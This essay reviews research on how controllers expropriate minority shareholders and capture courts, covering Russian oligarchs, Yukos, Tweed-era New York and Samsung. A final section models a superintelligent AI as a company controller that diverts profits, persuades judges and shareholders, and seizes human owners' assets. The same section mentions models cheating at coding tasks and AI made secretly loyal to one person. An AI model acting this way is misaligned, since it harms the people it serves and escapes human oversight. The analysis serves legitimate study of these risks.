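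Foreign papers may have covered the abuses that companies were going to reverse anyway, such as the most outrageous ones. To test for this, Dyck and colleagues used the stakes that Hermitage held at the end of 1998, before most of the abuses and before its press campaigns began. Hermitage had a reason to publicise an abuse only if it owned shares in the company, and it could not have chosen its 1998 holdings in response to abuses that had not yet happened. Larger holdings in 1998 led to more foreign coverage, and the part of the coverage that these holdings predicted still made reversals significantly more likely.

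This is a clever solution, but besides talking to journalists, Hermitage also sued, lobbied officials and organised other shareholders, and any of these could have led to a reversal without a newspaper article. With only 17 covered abuses, the size of the effect is also very uncertain. The study is good evidence that Hermitage's campaigns helped, but somewhat weaker evidence that newspaper coverage helped by itself.

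### Who was reading

Coverage in Russian newspapers had no detectable effect, even in *Vedomosti*, a Russian-language daily that the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal published jointly. Readers' distrust of papers that oligarchs used against one another might explain the result for other papers, but not for *Vedomosti*, which had much of its owners' credibility. Dyck and colleagues conclude that the audience mattered more than the source.

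A fund manager in London who read about Gazprom could refuse to buy its shares, whereas a pensioner reading about it in Moscow in *Vedomosti* could do nothing. After the 1998 default, Russian companies badly wanted to raise money abroad again but found it extremely hard. Their owners also wanted to be welcome in the West, partly for prestige and partly because they might one day need asylum. The World Economic Forum in Davos withdrew an invitation to the oligarch Oleg Deripaska after newspapers covered lawsuits accusing him of bribery and money laundering. Zingales adds that, even with a powerful audience, coverage works only when the behaviour breaks norms that society widely accepts.

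Dyck and colleagues attribute half of the reversals mainly to intervention by a regulator (36%) or politicians (14%). In another 29%, publicity strengthened opponents who were already fighting the company, such as the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, a lender that opposed a share issue at the truck maker Kamaz. In the remaining 21%, the company appeared to change course voluntarily, and it is hard to tell whether the press influenced the decision.

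The officials who stepped in were not entirely free of the oligarchs, since they needed encouragement to act. Browder recalled that Vasiliev, the head of the securities commission, sometimes asked Hermitage to raise a point in the press because he could not safely be the first to attack. He could act once there was a scandal to respond to. In the court model, such publicity raises *V*, the value an official puts on deciding correctly, because it makes a wrong decision more embarrassing. It would not help an official whom the controller could destroy regardless of press coverage.

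Politicians could also have their own motives for intervening. Vladimir Putin intervened at the electricity monopoly UES when the Western press was attacking its chairman, Anatoly Chubais, his political rival. The shareholders benefited because their complaint suited Putin.

Abuses became rarer over the period. Among companies whose shares Hermitage held in 1998, the proportion committing an abuse in any six-month period fell from 15% to zero. Among the others, it fell from 4% to under 1%. Dyck and colleagues think managers were learning to fear the foreign press. But the economy was also recovering, which makes honest management more attractive, and many controllers had already bought or diluted away the shares worth stealing.

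The publicity was vulnerable. Troika stopped publishing its bulletin in 2002 after its clients, who disliked the bad press, lobbied against it. In November 2005 Russia refused to let Browder back into the country. Controllers had no such power over the Financial Times, but its reporters depended on people inside Russia to find the documents and explain them. Even when a foreign paper covered an abuse, the company went ahead with it unchanged about 40% of the time.

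### Foreign shareholders as the controller's shield

Logvinenko (2018), in *Control and Access*, argues that Russian controllers also courted Western investors because foreign shareholders helped to protect the controllers themselves, a motive that had little to do with treating shareholders well.

In his account, oligarchs profit from weak courts because they can settle disputes through political connections and keep competitors out. But weak courts also leave them exposed to the state, since their oil wells and smelters are in Russia and the next government may favour other people. An oligarch can protect himself against other shareholders by owning just over half of a company, but that stake does not protect him against a president.

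Selling minority stakes to foreigners helps protect an oligarch against seizure by the state. He turns part of an immovable Russian asset into money that he can keep in a country with reliable courts. If the state later seizes the company, it also harms foreign investors and may frighten off others whose money it wants. Logvinenko thinks this gives the state more to lose by seizing the company, but not that it makes the oligarch safe.

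He finds that three times, insiders opposed foreign investors until they had secured control of companies, then let them in. In the first privatisations, managers opposed foreign buyers while competing for the workers' shares. By the end, managers and workers held majority stakes in 65% of firms and outsiders in only 8%. The government then introduced basic rules for foreign investors, who made over 90% of the purchases in the stock market boom of 1994. In 1995 the oligarchs agreed among themselves to keep foreigners out of the loans-for-shares auctions, but they welcomed foreign money once they had won. Foreign portfolio investment (purchases of shares and bonds that don't give the buyer control) rose from $8.9 billion in 1996 to $45.6 billion in 1997. In 2006, after the state and people close to Putin had gained control of the largest companies, the government removed most of the remaining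 restrictions on foreign capital.

Part of this pattern has a simpler explanation. The oligarchs might have excluded foreigners to limit rival bids when they were buying companies, then invited them in to attract more bidders when they were selling shares, even if they had never worried about the state. Khodorkovsky's remark about nationalisation is better evidence because it shows that at least one of them saw public shareholders as protection, although the state still took Yukos from him.

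This protection may not extend to Russian minority shareholders. Those who own shares in the same company as the foreigners may benefit, because a dividend normally goes to every share. But those who own shares in a subsidiary could be worse off. If the parent buys its subsidiary's oil too cheaply, the parent's foreign shareholders receive part of the gain and have little reason to object.

Oligarchs who can keep their wealth abroad also have less need for honest courts at home. Logvinenko concludes that access to foreign markets can make a corrupt regime more durable, because it gives the richest people some of the security they might otherwise have demanded for everyone. Foreign investors could thus force a company to reverse an abuse while making Russia less likely to develop courts that would prevent similar abuses.

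### What each restraint depends on

| Restraint | What the controller must still want or fear | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lost growth | A company that earns more in future | The controller expects to lose the company, its prospects worsen, or the theft does not slow it down |
| The controller's own profit share | Dividends on a large stake | The stake is small, or taking the money costs almost nothing |
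| Debt | Income from a company that would collapse if it did not pay | The payment exceeds what the controller expects to get out of the company |
| Reputation with investors | More of their money, or a good price for shares still to sell | The controller has enough capital, or the last sale is near |
| Customers, suppliers and competitors | Trade that could go elsewhere | The company is a monopoly, or outsiders cannot tell how much is missing |
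| A structure that makes theft conspicuous | The reaction of whoever notices | Nobody who notices can do anything, or the controller buys a related firm |
| Foreign press coverage | Capital, acceptance or refuge abroad | The controller stops needing them, or silences the people who supply the facts |
| Foreign shareholders | Protection from a stronger state | The state accepts the cost of seizure, and local shareholders may get no protection at all |
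| Morals | A clear conscience | Someone less scrupulous buys control |

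## Whose property is safe in an oligarchy, and how enforcers regained independence

A controller who has finished taking other people's property has a lot of her own to lose. Advocates of rapid privatisation in Russia therefore expected the new owners to demand honest courts. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny wrote in 1998 that private owners would lobby the government for institutions to protect property, so privatisation could come before those institutions. The prediction mostly failed in Russia, and Hoff and Stiglitz, who quote it in *After the Big Bang*, object that no theory explained how it would come true.

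### Why rich owners may prefer weak courts

Sonin (2002), in *Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights*, starts from the fact that people whom the state does not protect have to protect themselves, by hiring guards and lawyers or cultivating officials. This protection is expensive to maintain, but a rich person can also use it to take things from people who have less protection.

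In Sonin's model, everyone divides their wealth between spending now, investing, and private protection. People then gain or lose investments in a struggle over property. Someone who invests *k* and spends *h* on protection ends up with a share of everyone's investments in proportion to

k × h^θ

where θ measures how badly the state protects property. If θ is zero, the courts protect everyone fully, and nobody spends anything on guards.

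Suppose the cement founder has $10 million and each of 90 neighbours has $1 million. If the courts are honest and people care equally about the present and the future, everyone spends half their wealth and invests the other half. If θ is 1, they spend a third, invest a third and put a third into protection.

| | Founder's capital | Each neighbour's capital | Total capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest courts (θ = 0) | $5 million | $500,000 | $50 million |
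| Weak courts (θ = 1) | $17.5 million | $175,000 | $33.3 million |

The founder invests ten times as much as a neighbour and spends ten times as much on protection, so with weak courts her share is a hundred times as large as his. Weak courts reduce the economy's capital by a third but more than triple hers.

She would prefer strong courts if there were only five neighbours. Weak courts would then leave her with $4.8 million of capital instead of $5 million, because the neighbours would have too little to be worth robbing. The model therefore supports part of the optimists' argument: as the rich take more, less is left to take, and their preference for weak courts fades. But Sonin finds that this may not happen fast enough. If the political system strongly favours the rich, the economy can settle permanently into high inequality, insecure property and slow growth.

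Oil and gas make this worse. The officials and lawyers who help an owner seize a neighbour's factory can also help her get an export licence or a share of foreign aid, so she has more reason to retain them where more of these benefits are available.

### Controllers who would all gain from honest courts

In Sonin's model, rich owners oppose honest courts because they profit from theft. Hoff and Stiglitz show that controllers may fail to get honest courts even when such courts would make nearly all controllers better off.

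In their model, many people each control a company and can either build it up or strip its assets. No one is powerful enough to buy protection alone, but together they can vote to establish the rule of law, meaning courts that enforce property rights predictably and for everyone. Those who build up their companies vote for it because they need it to keep what they build, while those who strip assets don't vote for it.

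In one of their examples, building earns 1 if the rule of law arrives and 0.25 if it doesn't. Stripping earns anything from 0 to 1, depending on the controller and the company, with every amount equally common. The chance that the rule of law arrives is the square of the fraction who vote for it.

If everyone builds, the rule of law is certain, building earns 1 and nobody wants to strip. Suppose 1% of controllers strip anyway. The chance of the rule of law falls to 98%, and the expected return from building falls to 0.985. The 1.5% of controllers who can get more than that by stripping will now do so, which lowers the chance again and leads more controllers to strip. The process stops only when two thirds of controllers are stripping. The chance of the rule of law is then one in nine, the expected return from building is one third, and only the controllers who would gain least from stripping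 still build.

No controller can earn more than 1 by stripping, so none would have been worse off if all had built. Each ignored the effect of his choice on everyone else's prospects. The result rests on an assumption about politics. In this example, the rule of law takes nothing away from strippers, so they would have no strong reason to vote against it. In the general model, it can reduce what they get from stripping, which gives them a stronger reason to vote against it.

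Hoff and Stiglitz think free movement of money abroad made Russia's position worse, because people who stripped assets could move their wealth to safety and people who built businesses could not. More than $15–20 billion a year left the country between 1995 and 2001. In a 1999 survey, about three quarters of firms in Russia, Ukraine, Moldova and Kyrgyzstan said they were not confident that the legal system would uphold their contract and property rights, compared with a quarter in Poland.

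### Buying protection à la carte

The same survey asked nearly 4,000 firms in 22 former communist countries about payments to officials. In *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000) used the answers to identify "captor" firms, which privately paid officials to shape new laws and regulations. They compared countries where such payments were common with countries where they were rare.

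In *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann summarise findings that captor firms in high-capture countries grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were over five times as likely to say that their property had become more secure. Captors had few advantages in low-capture countries. But firms as a whole grew less than half as fast in high-capture countries as in low-capture ones, and the average firm also felt less secure. The original paper estimates the loss at about ten percentage points of growth over three years.

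Hellman and colleagues found that large companies inherited from the communist period tended to have influence already and did not need to pay for it. Captors were more often new private firms trying to compete with them. New firms whose property the state protected poorly were almost twice as likely to become captors as new firms with better protection. Many of the poorly protected firms were presumably paying for security that honest courts would have provided for free.

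The survey relies on firms' own accounts of bribery from a single year, and a fast-growing firm can afford larger bribes, so it cannot show that capture caused all of the extra growth. It is better evidence that firms could buy protection. If they could, there is less reason to expect owners to campaign for courts that protect everyone, since a firm that has already bought protection gains less from such courts and may lose its advantage over its rivals.

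### Secure for some owners

An economy can run for decades with property rights enforced only for some owners. In *The Politics of Property Rights*, Haber, Razo and Maurer (2003) ask why political violence does not always bring economic stagnation. Mexico enforced property rights selectively under Porfirio Díaz, who ruled for most of the years from 1876 to 1911, and then went through almost two decades of revolutions, coups and assassinations. They argue that a government can supply property rights as a private good to particular owners, and that its promises to them can remain believable even when governments keep changing. An owner can make such a promise safer by giving a share of the profits to a general or provincial governor, who has power of his own and will object if the president breaks it.

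In Acemoglu's model (*Oligarchic versus Democratic Societies*), the big producers who run an oligarchy protect their own property and keep taxes low, which encourages them to invest. They also make it expensive to start a new firm. Fewer new firms means less competition for workers, so wages stay low and profits high. In a democracy, voters tax producers more heavily but leave the market open to new firms.

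An oligarchy may therefore start out richer, but it falls behind once the best opportunities have moved to people or industries outside the elite. Acemoglu's example is the Caribbean, which was among the richest places in the world in the eighteenth century. The planters' estates were very secure, and their slaves had almost no rights. The planters invested heavily in sugar but had no interest in encouraging new industries, and the more democratic northeastern United States overtook the region.

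A minority shareholder fits awkwardly into this scheme because his company's property can be secure while his claim on its controller is worthless. He may even gain from the oligarchy. Suppose the founder uses her connections to keep out rival cement makers, which raises yearly profits from $10 million to $15 million. She also uses them to weaken investor protection from *k* = 10 to *k* = 2 in La Porta and colleagues' model. The outsiders' total rises slightly, from $6.5 million to $6.8 million, because they receive a smaller share of a larger profit. Builders pay for that larger profit through higher cement prices. If she weakens protection to *k* = 0.7, the outsiders get nothing, even if the company's kilns are secure.

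### Who protects the oligarchs?

Oligarchs who have escaped the courts still have to worry about each other. *Dictators and Oligarchs* (Guriev and Sonin, 2007) models two oligarchs who can each produce or try to rob the other. The following made-up figures, which fit the model's assumptions, show what one oligarch's yearly income might be.

| | The other produces | The other steals |
|---|---|---|
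| He produces | 10 | 2 |
| He steals | 13 | 6 |

Each does better by stealing, whatever the other does, so both steal and get 6 when they could have had 10. They would like a ruler to stop them. This example covers a single year and assumes that stopping the theft costs him 3.

A weak ruler is one whom either oligarch can overthrow alone. If he stops the theft, each oligarch earns 10 but could get 13 by removing him and robbing the other. The ruler would have to pay each of them 3 to stay loyal, on top of the cost of enforcement, so he lets them steal.

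A strong ruler falls only if both oligarchs turn against him, so he needs just one ally. He leaves that ally with 6, the amount the ally could have had anyway, and takes everything from the other. He collects 14 and spends 3 if he stops the theft, but collects only 6 if he doesn't, so he enforces property rights against everyone except himself.

An oligarch who doesn't know whether he will be the ally or the victim can expect 3 on average, half of what he gets under a weak ruler. A strong ruler is worth having only if the oligarchs can often dictate terms to him, at least 55% of the time with these figures. They also can't easily reverse the choice of a strong ruler, because when one of them moves against him, he can bribe the other. Guriev and Sonin conclude that oligarchs in an unpredictable economy will often stick with a weak ruler and put up with the theft.

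According to Guriev and Sonin, most of Russia's oligarchs took the risk and supported Vladimir Putin's first campaign for president, which promised law and order. In July 2000, a few months after he won, he told business leaders that "you have yourselves formed this very state" (Hellman and Kaufmann, *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*). In 1996, seven bankers had controlled half the economy, according to one of them. By 2007, two of the seven were in exile and another was in prison.

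The prisoner was Khodorkovsky, whom police arrested in October 2003, when Yukos had been treating its shareholders well for several years. The tax authorities then demanded more than $20 billion from the company. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yuganskneftegaz, one of the subsidiaries whose outside shareholders Yukos had shut out in 1999. The buyer was an unknown firm, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006 and was liquidated the following year, and its shareholders received nothing.

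Some of them later won in foreign courts. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Russia to pay about €1.9 billion to everyone who had held Yukos shares at the end, and Russia refused. That year, arbitrators in The Hague also awarded $50 billion to offshore companies that had held the former controllers' majority stake. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge to this award in October 2025, but the award gives nothing to the small shareholders.

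Khodorkovsky's better behaviour after 1999 made minority shareholders' losses larger. Investors who trusted him enough to pay a high price for Yukos shares in 2003 had more to lose than those who had bought when people expected him to steal. A controller's good conduct protects minority shareholders only from him, but a stronger power that wants his company will usually take their share of its value too.

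Russian prosecutors have asked courts to seize many more companies since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, often arguing that a privatisation in the 1990s was illegal or that the owner was corrupt. At Solikamsk Magnesium Works, the courts took the large shareholders' stakes and then the shares that small investors had bought on the Moscow Exchange. The central bank objected, and the small investors later received compensation. When a court seized Konstantin Strukov's controlling stake in the gold miner Yuzhuralzoloto in July 2025, the other shareholders kept their shares, though the price fell sharply. The Russian state evidently wants a working stock market enough to spare small shareholders in some cases, but those at Yuzhuralzoloto have no say over who controls the company next.

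### How New York got rid of its bought judges

The United States after the Civil War is the best-known case of enforcers regaining independence from the people who had dominated them. Glaeser and colleagues note that in the 1830s Alexis de Tocqueville found Americans unusually equal and had never heard anyone accused of using his wealth to buy votes. Industry then produced enormous companies. An official report of 1832 listed only 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000, but by 1917, 278 companies had more than $20 million. William Tweed, who ran New York City's Democratic organisation, supplied Jay Gould with friendly judges whenever he needed them during the battles over the Erie Railroad. Transport companies bribed officials for public land, sometimes on 999-year leases at a dollar.

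Several groups broke Tweed's hold on the courts, and none of them could have done it alone. Lawyers founded a city bar association in 1870, partly out of disgust at the judges, and later gathered the evidence against the judges. A political rival of Tweed obtained copies of the city's secret accounts, and the *New York Times* printed them in July 1871. The paper could embarrass Tweed but not remove him. Bankers could do more immediate harm by refusing to lend to a city that would not open its books. That November, voters threw out most of his candidates. Tweed's organisation routinely falsified votes, but it ran only one city, and the state legislature also answered to voters elsewhere. In 1872 the legislators impeached George Barnard, the judge who had been most useful to Gould, and removed him from office. A second judge, Albert Cardozo, resigned to avoid the same fate, and the state senate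 dismissed a third.

Erie's foreign shareholders acted separately. They owned much of the railroad's stock but could not make Gould count their votes. In March 1872 their agents forced him out, partly by paying some of his directors to change sides. The shareholders regained their company by using Gould's methods, which did not make the courts more honest.

Reform took much longer in national politics, where the companies were larger. State legislatures chose US senators, so a company that could buy a legislature could help choose a senator. Glaeser and colleagues describe the trusts, the large business combinations of the time, as a way to gain power over the Senate and the courts as well as prices.

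Other businesses were among the first to fight back. Farmers and merchants resented paying railroads more than favoured customers such as Standard Oil did. They had votes in many states and money for lobbying, and Congress began to regulate railroad rates in 1887. From 1902 the journalist Ida Tarbell published a long investigation of Standard Oil in a magazine with several hundred thousand readers. Her father had been a small oil producer competing with the company. Theodore Roosevelt's government sued a railroad combination that J. P. Morgan had helped create, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1904. Congress banned corporate donations to federal campaigns in 1907, and in 1913 a constitutional amendment let voters elect senators directly.

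Glaeser and colleagues attribute the recovery to the underlying strength of American democracy, which gave Theodore Roosevelt, Woodrow Wilson and Franklin Roosevelt the means to restrain powerful companies once the public demanded it. This is one country's history, not a test, but the survey of former communist countries points the same way. Hellman and colleagues estimate that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could reduce the extent of state capture by 15–30 percentage points. In Acemoglu's model, an oligarchy can also end from within, when owners whose firms have fallen behind come to prefer democracy. This partly fits the American record, since many of the reformers were businessmen whom larger companies were squeezing.

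The limits of Gould's power probably helped New York's stock market keep growing, and I think they also mattered most for the recovery. He could not buy the *Times* or the voters of the whole state. The rich also fought one another, and each side had reason to expose the other's bribes. In Russia, by contrast, oligarchs bought newspapers and television stations to use in such fights, and a president they could not remove eventually won.

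The recovery also came too late for many who needed it. When Congress passed a general securities law in 1933, anyone who had owned Erie shares when Gould diluted them was dead or very old.

### South Korea after the Samsung merger

South Korea moved faster. In 2015 Lee Jae-yong, the heir to the Samsung group, owned about 23% of Cheil Industries, one of the group's companies. He owned no shares in another, Samsung C&T, which held a valuable stake in Samsung Electronics. The two companies proposed a merger that would give C&T's shareholders 0.35 of a Cheil share for each C&T share. Elliott, an American hedge fund with about 7% of C&T, objected that this was far too little. The merger needed two thirds of the votes cast and received 69.5%. It would have failed without the National Pension Service, which invests the pensions of ordinary Koreans and held about 11% of C&T.

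In 2016 journalists revealed that a friend of President Park Geun-hye had been collecting money from large companies, including Samsung. Huge crowds protested every week, parliament impeached Park, and the Constitutional Court removed her in March 2017. Judges convicted a former minister of pressing the pension fund to support the merger and convicted Lee of bribing Park. Lee spent about a year and a half in prison, and a later president pardoned him in 2022. In a separate trial over the merger itself, Lee won at every level, including the Supreme Court in July 2025.

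The acquittals need not mean that Samsung dominated the courts. Korean law based the exchange ratio between listed companies on their recent share prices, so a controller could gain a great deal by choosing when to merge them. Directors also owed their duties to the company, not to its shareholders. A trade agreement let Elliott take the Korean government to international arbitration, a remedy that C&T's Korean shareholders lacked. In 2023 the arbitrators awarded Elliott about $54 million plus interest and costs, which the government contested.

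They could vote, however. About 14 million Koreans, more than a quarter of the population, own shares, and many blame low share prices on controlling families. In March 2025 parliament passed a bill to extend directors' duties to shareholders, over the objections of business groups, but the acting president vetoed it. In June voters elected Lee Jae-myung, who is not related to the Samsung family and had promised to raise share prices. In July parliament passed a stronger version that also limited controllers' votes in the election of audit committee members. In August it required large listed companies to allow cumulative voting. Cumulative voting did little for outside shareholders in the Yukos subsidiaries, but by the time Korea adopted this requirement, its judges had twice sent the head of the country's largest business group to prison.

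## What changes when the controller is a superintelligent AI

The controllers in the earlier sections were people. They could go to prison, they would die, and most of them eventually needed other people's money. A superintelligent AI may differ in all three respects, and each difference changes a term in one of the earlier models.

| Term | What changes with a superintelligent AI | Effect on human owners |
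|---|---|---|
| Controller's share of the profits | Zero if the AI manages without owning | Hurts |
| Cost of diverting value | Falls, because the AI can hide or justify transfers cheaply | Hurts |
| Gap in power over judges | Outgrows any judge's integrity | Hurts |
| Need for outside capital | May be high at first, then fades | Helps early, hurts later |
| Time horizon | Longer, unless the AI expects to be replaced | Helps only if the AI loses income by robbing them |
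| Owners' ability to leave | Depends on whether rival controllers exist | Hurts if one AI runs everything |
| Concern for the owners | Could be anything from none to complete | Helps |

### A manager with no shares

An AI that manages a company but owns none of it has no share of the profits to restrain it. In La Porta and colleagues' diversion model, such an AI takes everything once *k*, the strength of shareholder protection, falls to 1. The cement founder, who owns 30%, does so only once *k* falls to 0.7.

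Companies often discourage human managers from diverting profits by giving them shares. Suppose humans keep a fraction *b* of the shares and give the AI the rest. The AI then diverts *b*/*k* of the profits, and the humans receive *b* × (1 − *b*/*k*). If *k* is below 2, the humans do best by keeping *k*/2 of the shares, and they receive *k*/4 of the profits. At *k* = 0.1, this means giving the AI 95% of the company and receiving 2.5% of its profits. If they keep 10% or more of the shares, they receive nothing.

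An AI could set up intermediary companies cheaply and might face little legal risk, so *k* would probably be low. Beren Millidge points out that investors already find it hard to see inside a company. He expects AI-run companies to be much harder to follow, because the AIs will probably be smarter and faster than their investors, better at coordinating with each other, and working in industries investors have never seen before.

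A small share of a huge economy could still be worth a lot. If output grew a thousandfold, 2.5% of it would be 25 times what the world produces today. But the humans' last 5% of the shares would also need protection, because an AI that dominates the courts could dilute it, as Yukos planned to dilute its subsidiaries' outside shareholders.

### Judges who believe the controller

An AI that could ruin any judge would win every case in the court model, because its advantage in power would exceed any *V*, the value a judge puts on ruling correctly. But a sufficiently persuasive AI might not need to threaten anyone, because it could convince the judge that its side was right. His *V* would then give him a reason to rule for the AI, so it could win before an honest judge as easily as before a corrupt one.

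Persuasion also weakens rules that require the outside shareholders' approval. *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, a 2026 essay by Jan Kulveit, compares humans facing much more capable AIs to a five-year-old whose parents can usually change what she wants, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. An AI that could do this to shareholders would win their vote without disqualifying any of them.

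AI judges and regulators are attractive because only the difference in power matters. An AI on the owners' side that is as capable as the controller would close that gap.

### Capital and patience

Khodorkovsky began to treat shareholders well when Yukos needed cheap capital. AI-run companies may also need it at first. Millidge expects fast growth to make capital scarce and bring high returns to those who already own it, who would be humans at the start.

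In Gomes's model, however, reputation restrains a controller only while she has shares left to sell, and AI-run companies might soon stop selling shares. Businesses in new industries can often pay for their own growth. According to Millidge, many industrialists borrowed a little to buy one factory or mine and built an empire from its profits. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They add that if a few investors held nearly all the wealth, companies would have little reason to go public to raise money from everyone else's savings.

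A longer time horizon should discourage a controller who owns shares from stripping the company. If the cement founder discounted future money by 6% a year instead of 10%, her dividends from running the company honestly would be worth $300 million instead of $60 million, so she would have much more to lose. An AI without shares would receive no dividends, so patience would not give it this reason to stop diverting profits. A patient AI would still maintain the kilns, but it might neglect them if it expected its developers to replace it next year.

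### An AI that cares about its owners

None of the models so far allows for a controller who wants the shareholders to do well. Suppose an AI with no shares values a dollar that reaches the owners at a fraction *w* of a dollar it can use for its own purposes. In the diversion model it then takes

(1 − w) / k

of the profits. If *w* is 1, it takes nothing, even in a country without courts.

Concern for the owners restrains the AI as much as an equal profit share would, without requiring them to give up any shares. At *k* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.95, the AI diverts half the profits and the owners receive the other half, which is 20 times what they got by giving it 95% of the company. But at *w* = 0.9, it takes everything. Weak enforcers matter less if the AI cares about its owners, but they leave very little room for error in how much it cares.

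The discussion under *On Owning Galaxies* is partly about whether developers can get that close. Critics of Scott Alexander's hopeful scenario, in which AIs follow their developers' published rules, objected that current models cheat at programming tasks. Alexander answered that he did not mean today's models comply fully, only that people might survive because developers kept trying this method until it worked. He also thought a chief executive would find it hard to make the AI secretly loyal to himself, because he would have to replace the staff who align the models, then retrain every important model over several months without anyone telling the government. One critic replied that a whole company might be able to do this even if its chief executive could not. Another suggested that whoever controlled the official copy of the rules could swap it at the last moment. An AI can therefore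 have a *w* of 1 for a few people and 0 for everyone else.

An AI with a high *w* for everyone might still not pay dividends. If it cares equally about all humans, it has no obvious reason to give more to a person with a million shares than to a person with none. It would protect people's welfare, and their shares only incidentally. An AI that only obeyed the law would protect the shares from theft, but a legislature can lawfully change what shares are worth, as the Clearway shareholder found in Delaware.

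### Thompson's four models

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes the opposite, that the AI puts no value on human welfare. It wants paperclips and needs zinc to make them, and humans own the zinc. Thompson then asks when the AI would still stop short of taking everything.

In the first of four models, a government can punish the AI. The AI would rather steal the zinc than buy it, but it would rather buy it than be punished, so it buys if it believes the threat. It believes the threat only if punishing a theft would leave humans better off than tolerating it. Thompson accepts that this protection disappears once the AI is far stronger than any government.

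The second model has several AIs, each able to rob the humans in its own territory but not to rob its rivals. If the local AI takes everything, some humans move their zinc production to a rival's territory and never come back. The AI can avoid this by skimming, which means taking only part of the zinc. Let *S* be what it gets in a year when it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year after people have left, and *T* what it gets every year if it only skims. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much it values a dollar of next year's income compared with a dollar today. Skimming is at least as good as taking everything if

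T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up this year by not taking everything. The left-hand side is *S* − *s*, the drop in its takings after it has robbed everyone, discounted by one year.

With *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the condition is 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI skims if it values next year's income at two thirds or more of this year's. When δ is exactly two thirds, both choices are worth 120 in today's money. When δ is 0.9, skimming is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 190. When δ is 0.5, skimming is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 110.

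In the third model, a single AI rules everywhere and nobody can leave. The same condition applies, but *s* is now low because people who have lost everything stop producing zinc. Thompson compares this AI to a rational autocrat, who taxes his subjects lightly enough that they keep working. The AI might commit itself to a fixed tax rate if this encouraged people to produce more. Thompson expects the AI to be patient, since it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that developers who train AIs to care only about the near future may make them more predatory. Some safety researchers favour such training because a short-sighted AI has less reason to seek power or resist shutdown.

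The AI in the fourth model has only one chance to deal with humans, so it has no future takings to protect and will steal any surplus they produce. The humans therefore produce only what they need to live on, and offer to make more if the AI pays first. Suppose buying zinc from them would net the AI 40, while ignoring them and using its resources elsewhere would net it 20. The zinc comes later, so the AI pays in advance if it values income then at least half as much as income now. Otherwise it ignores the humans, and they live at subsistence.

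Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures together: humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

### Owners who produce nothing

In all four models, humans make the zinc. Robbing them is costly because they then make less zinc or make it elsewhere. A minority shareholder makes nothing, and neither would a human owner who lived on income from assets that AIs managed.

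Thompson's condition extends to such owners. If the AI takes a zinc mine from a shareholder, the mine keeps producing, because AIs and robots were already doing all the work. The AI therefore loses no future income by taking everything, and *s* rises to at least *T*. If *s* = 40, the condition becomes 60δ ≥ 60, which requires δ = 1. If the AI keeps the mine's whole output of 100 every year, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 60, which is false. In general, when *s* is at least *T*, *S* − *s* is no larger than *S* − *T*, so the condition fails for any δ below 1 and the AI takes everything, however patient it is.

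Patience even makes robbery more attractive. At δ = 0.5, an AI that takes the mine gets 200 in today's money, and one that skims gets 80. At δ = 0.9, the figures are 1,000 and 400, so the gain from taking the mine instead of skimming rises from 120 to 600. The long life that protects Thompson's miners gives an AI more years to benefit from what it took from the owners.

Rearranging the condition gives the most that the AI would leave to humans each year:

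S − T ≤ δ × (S − s)

At δ = 0.9, the original miners could keep up to 81 of every 100, because the AI would lose 90 a year by robbing them. This limit depends only on what the AI would lose if the miners stopped cooperating, so owning the mine does not raise it.

Payment in advance fails for a similar reason. The miners could refuse to dig up zinc until they were paid, but an owner's mine already exists, so the AI can take it without paying.

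Rival AIs might still help an owner whose assets can move. If he could send his robots to another AI's territory before the local AI seized them, the local AI would risk losing them. But once the rival had the robots, it would not need their owner. It would have a reason to pay him only as long as it hoped to attract other owners with robots.

Taking human property could also harm the AI, even if humans produced nothing. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi allows that humans could be "pure rentiers" but argues that AIs would still respect their property, because seizing it might disrupt capital markets that the AIs use. This risk would lower *s*.

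### Could humans be useful after all?

Thompson uses the principle of comparative advantage to answer the objection that a superintelligent AI wouldn't need human labour. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him because typing would take time away from surgery. Similarly, Thompson argues, an AI might leave zinc production to humans so that it could use its computing power for interstellar engineering.

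Kulveit objects that an AI, unlike the surgeon, can copy itself. The opportunity cost of having an AI mine zinc is therefore the cost of running another copy, which could be far less than a human needs to live on.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of valuable work given enough computation, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. Human work is then worth at most the computation needed to replace it. Wages never reach zero, and on average they are higher than before AI, but labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher figure for the brain, eight billion people would then earn less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income.

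Restrepo's workers are also paid in a competitive market where nobody robs them, whereas Thompson's condition covers an AI that could. Suppose human labour adds 1 to a yearly output of 100 and that people would stop working if the AI took everything. Then *s* is 99, and at δ = 0.9 the AI would leave them at most 0.9. Comparative advantage gives humans some bargaining power as workers, which can earn them a wage but not a dividend.

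The wage might not be enough to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that land and energy will eventually limit growth, since investment cannot create more of them. It puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The economist Noah Smith makes the best case for good jobs in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, but it depends on something that limits AI and not humans. This could be a shortage of computing power. It could also be a law restricting the land and energy that data centres may use, but that law would need an enforcer that the AI did not dominate.

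Thompson's other reply concerns side effects. An AI's factories might poison a river even if the AI wants nothing from the people who drink from it. Following the economist Ronald Coase, Thompson suggests that humans could pay the AI to stop, provided the two sides can define and enforce the bargain cheaply. Humans would have more reason to pay if the damage were worse.

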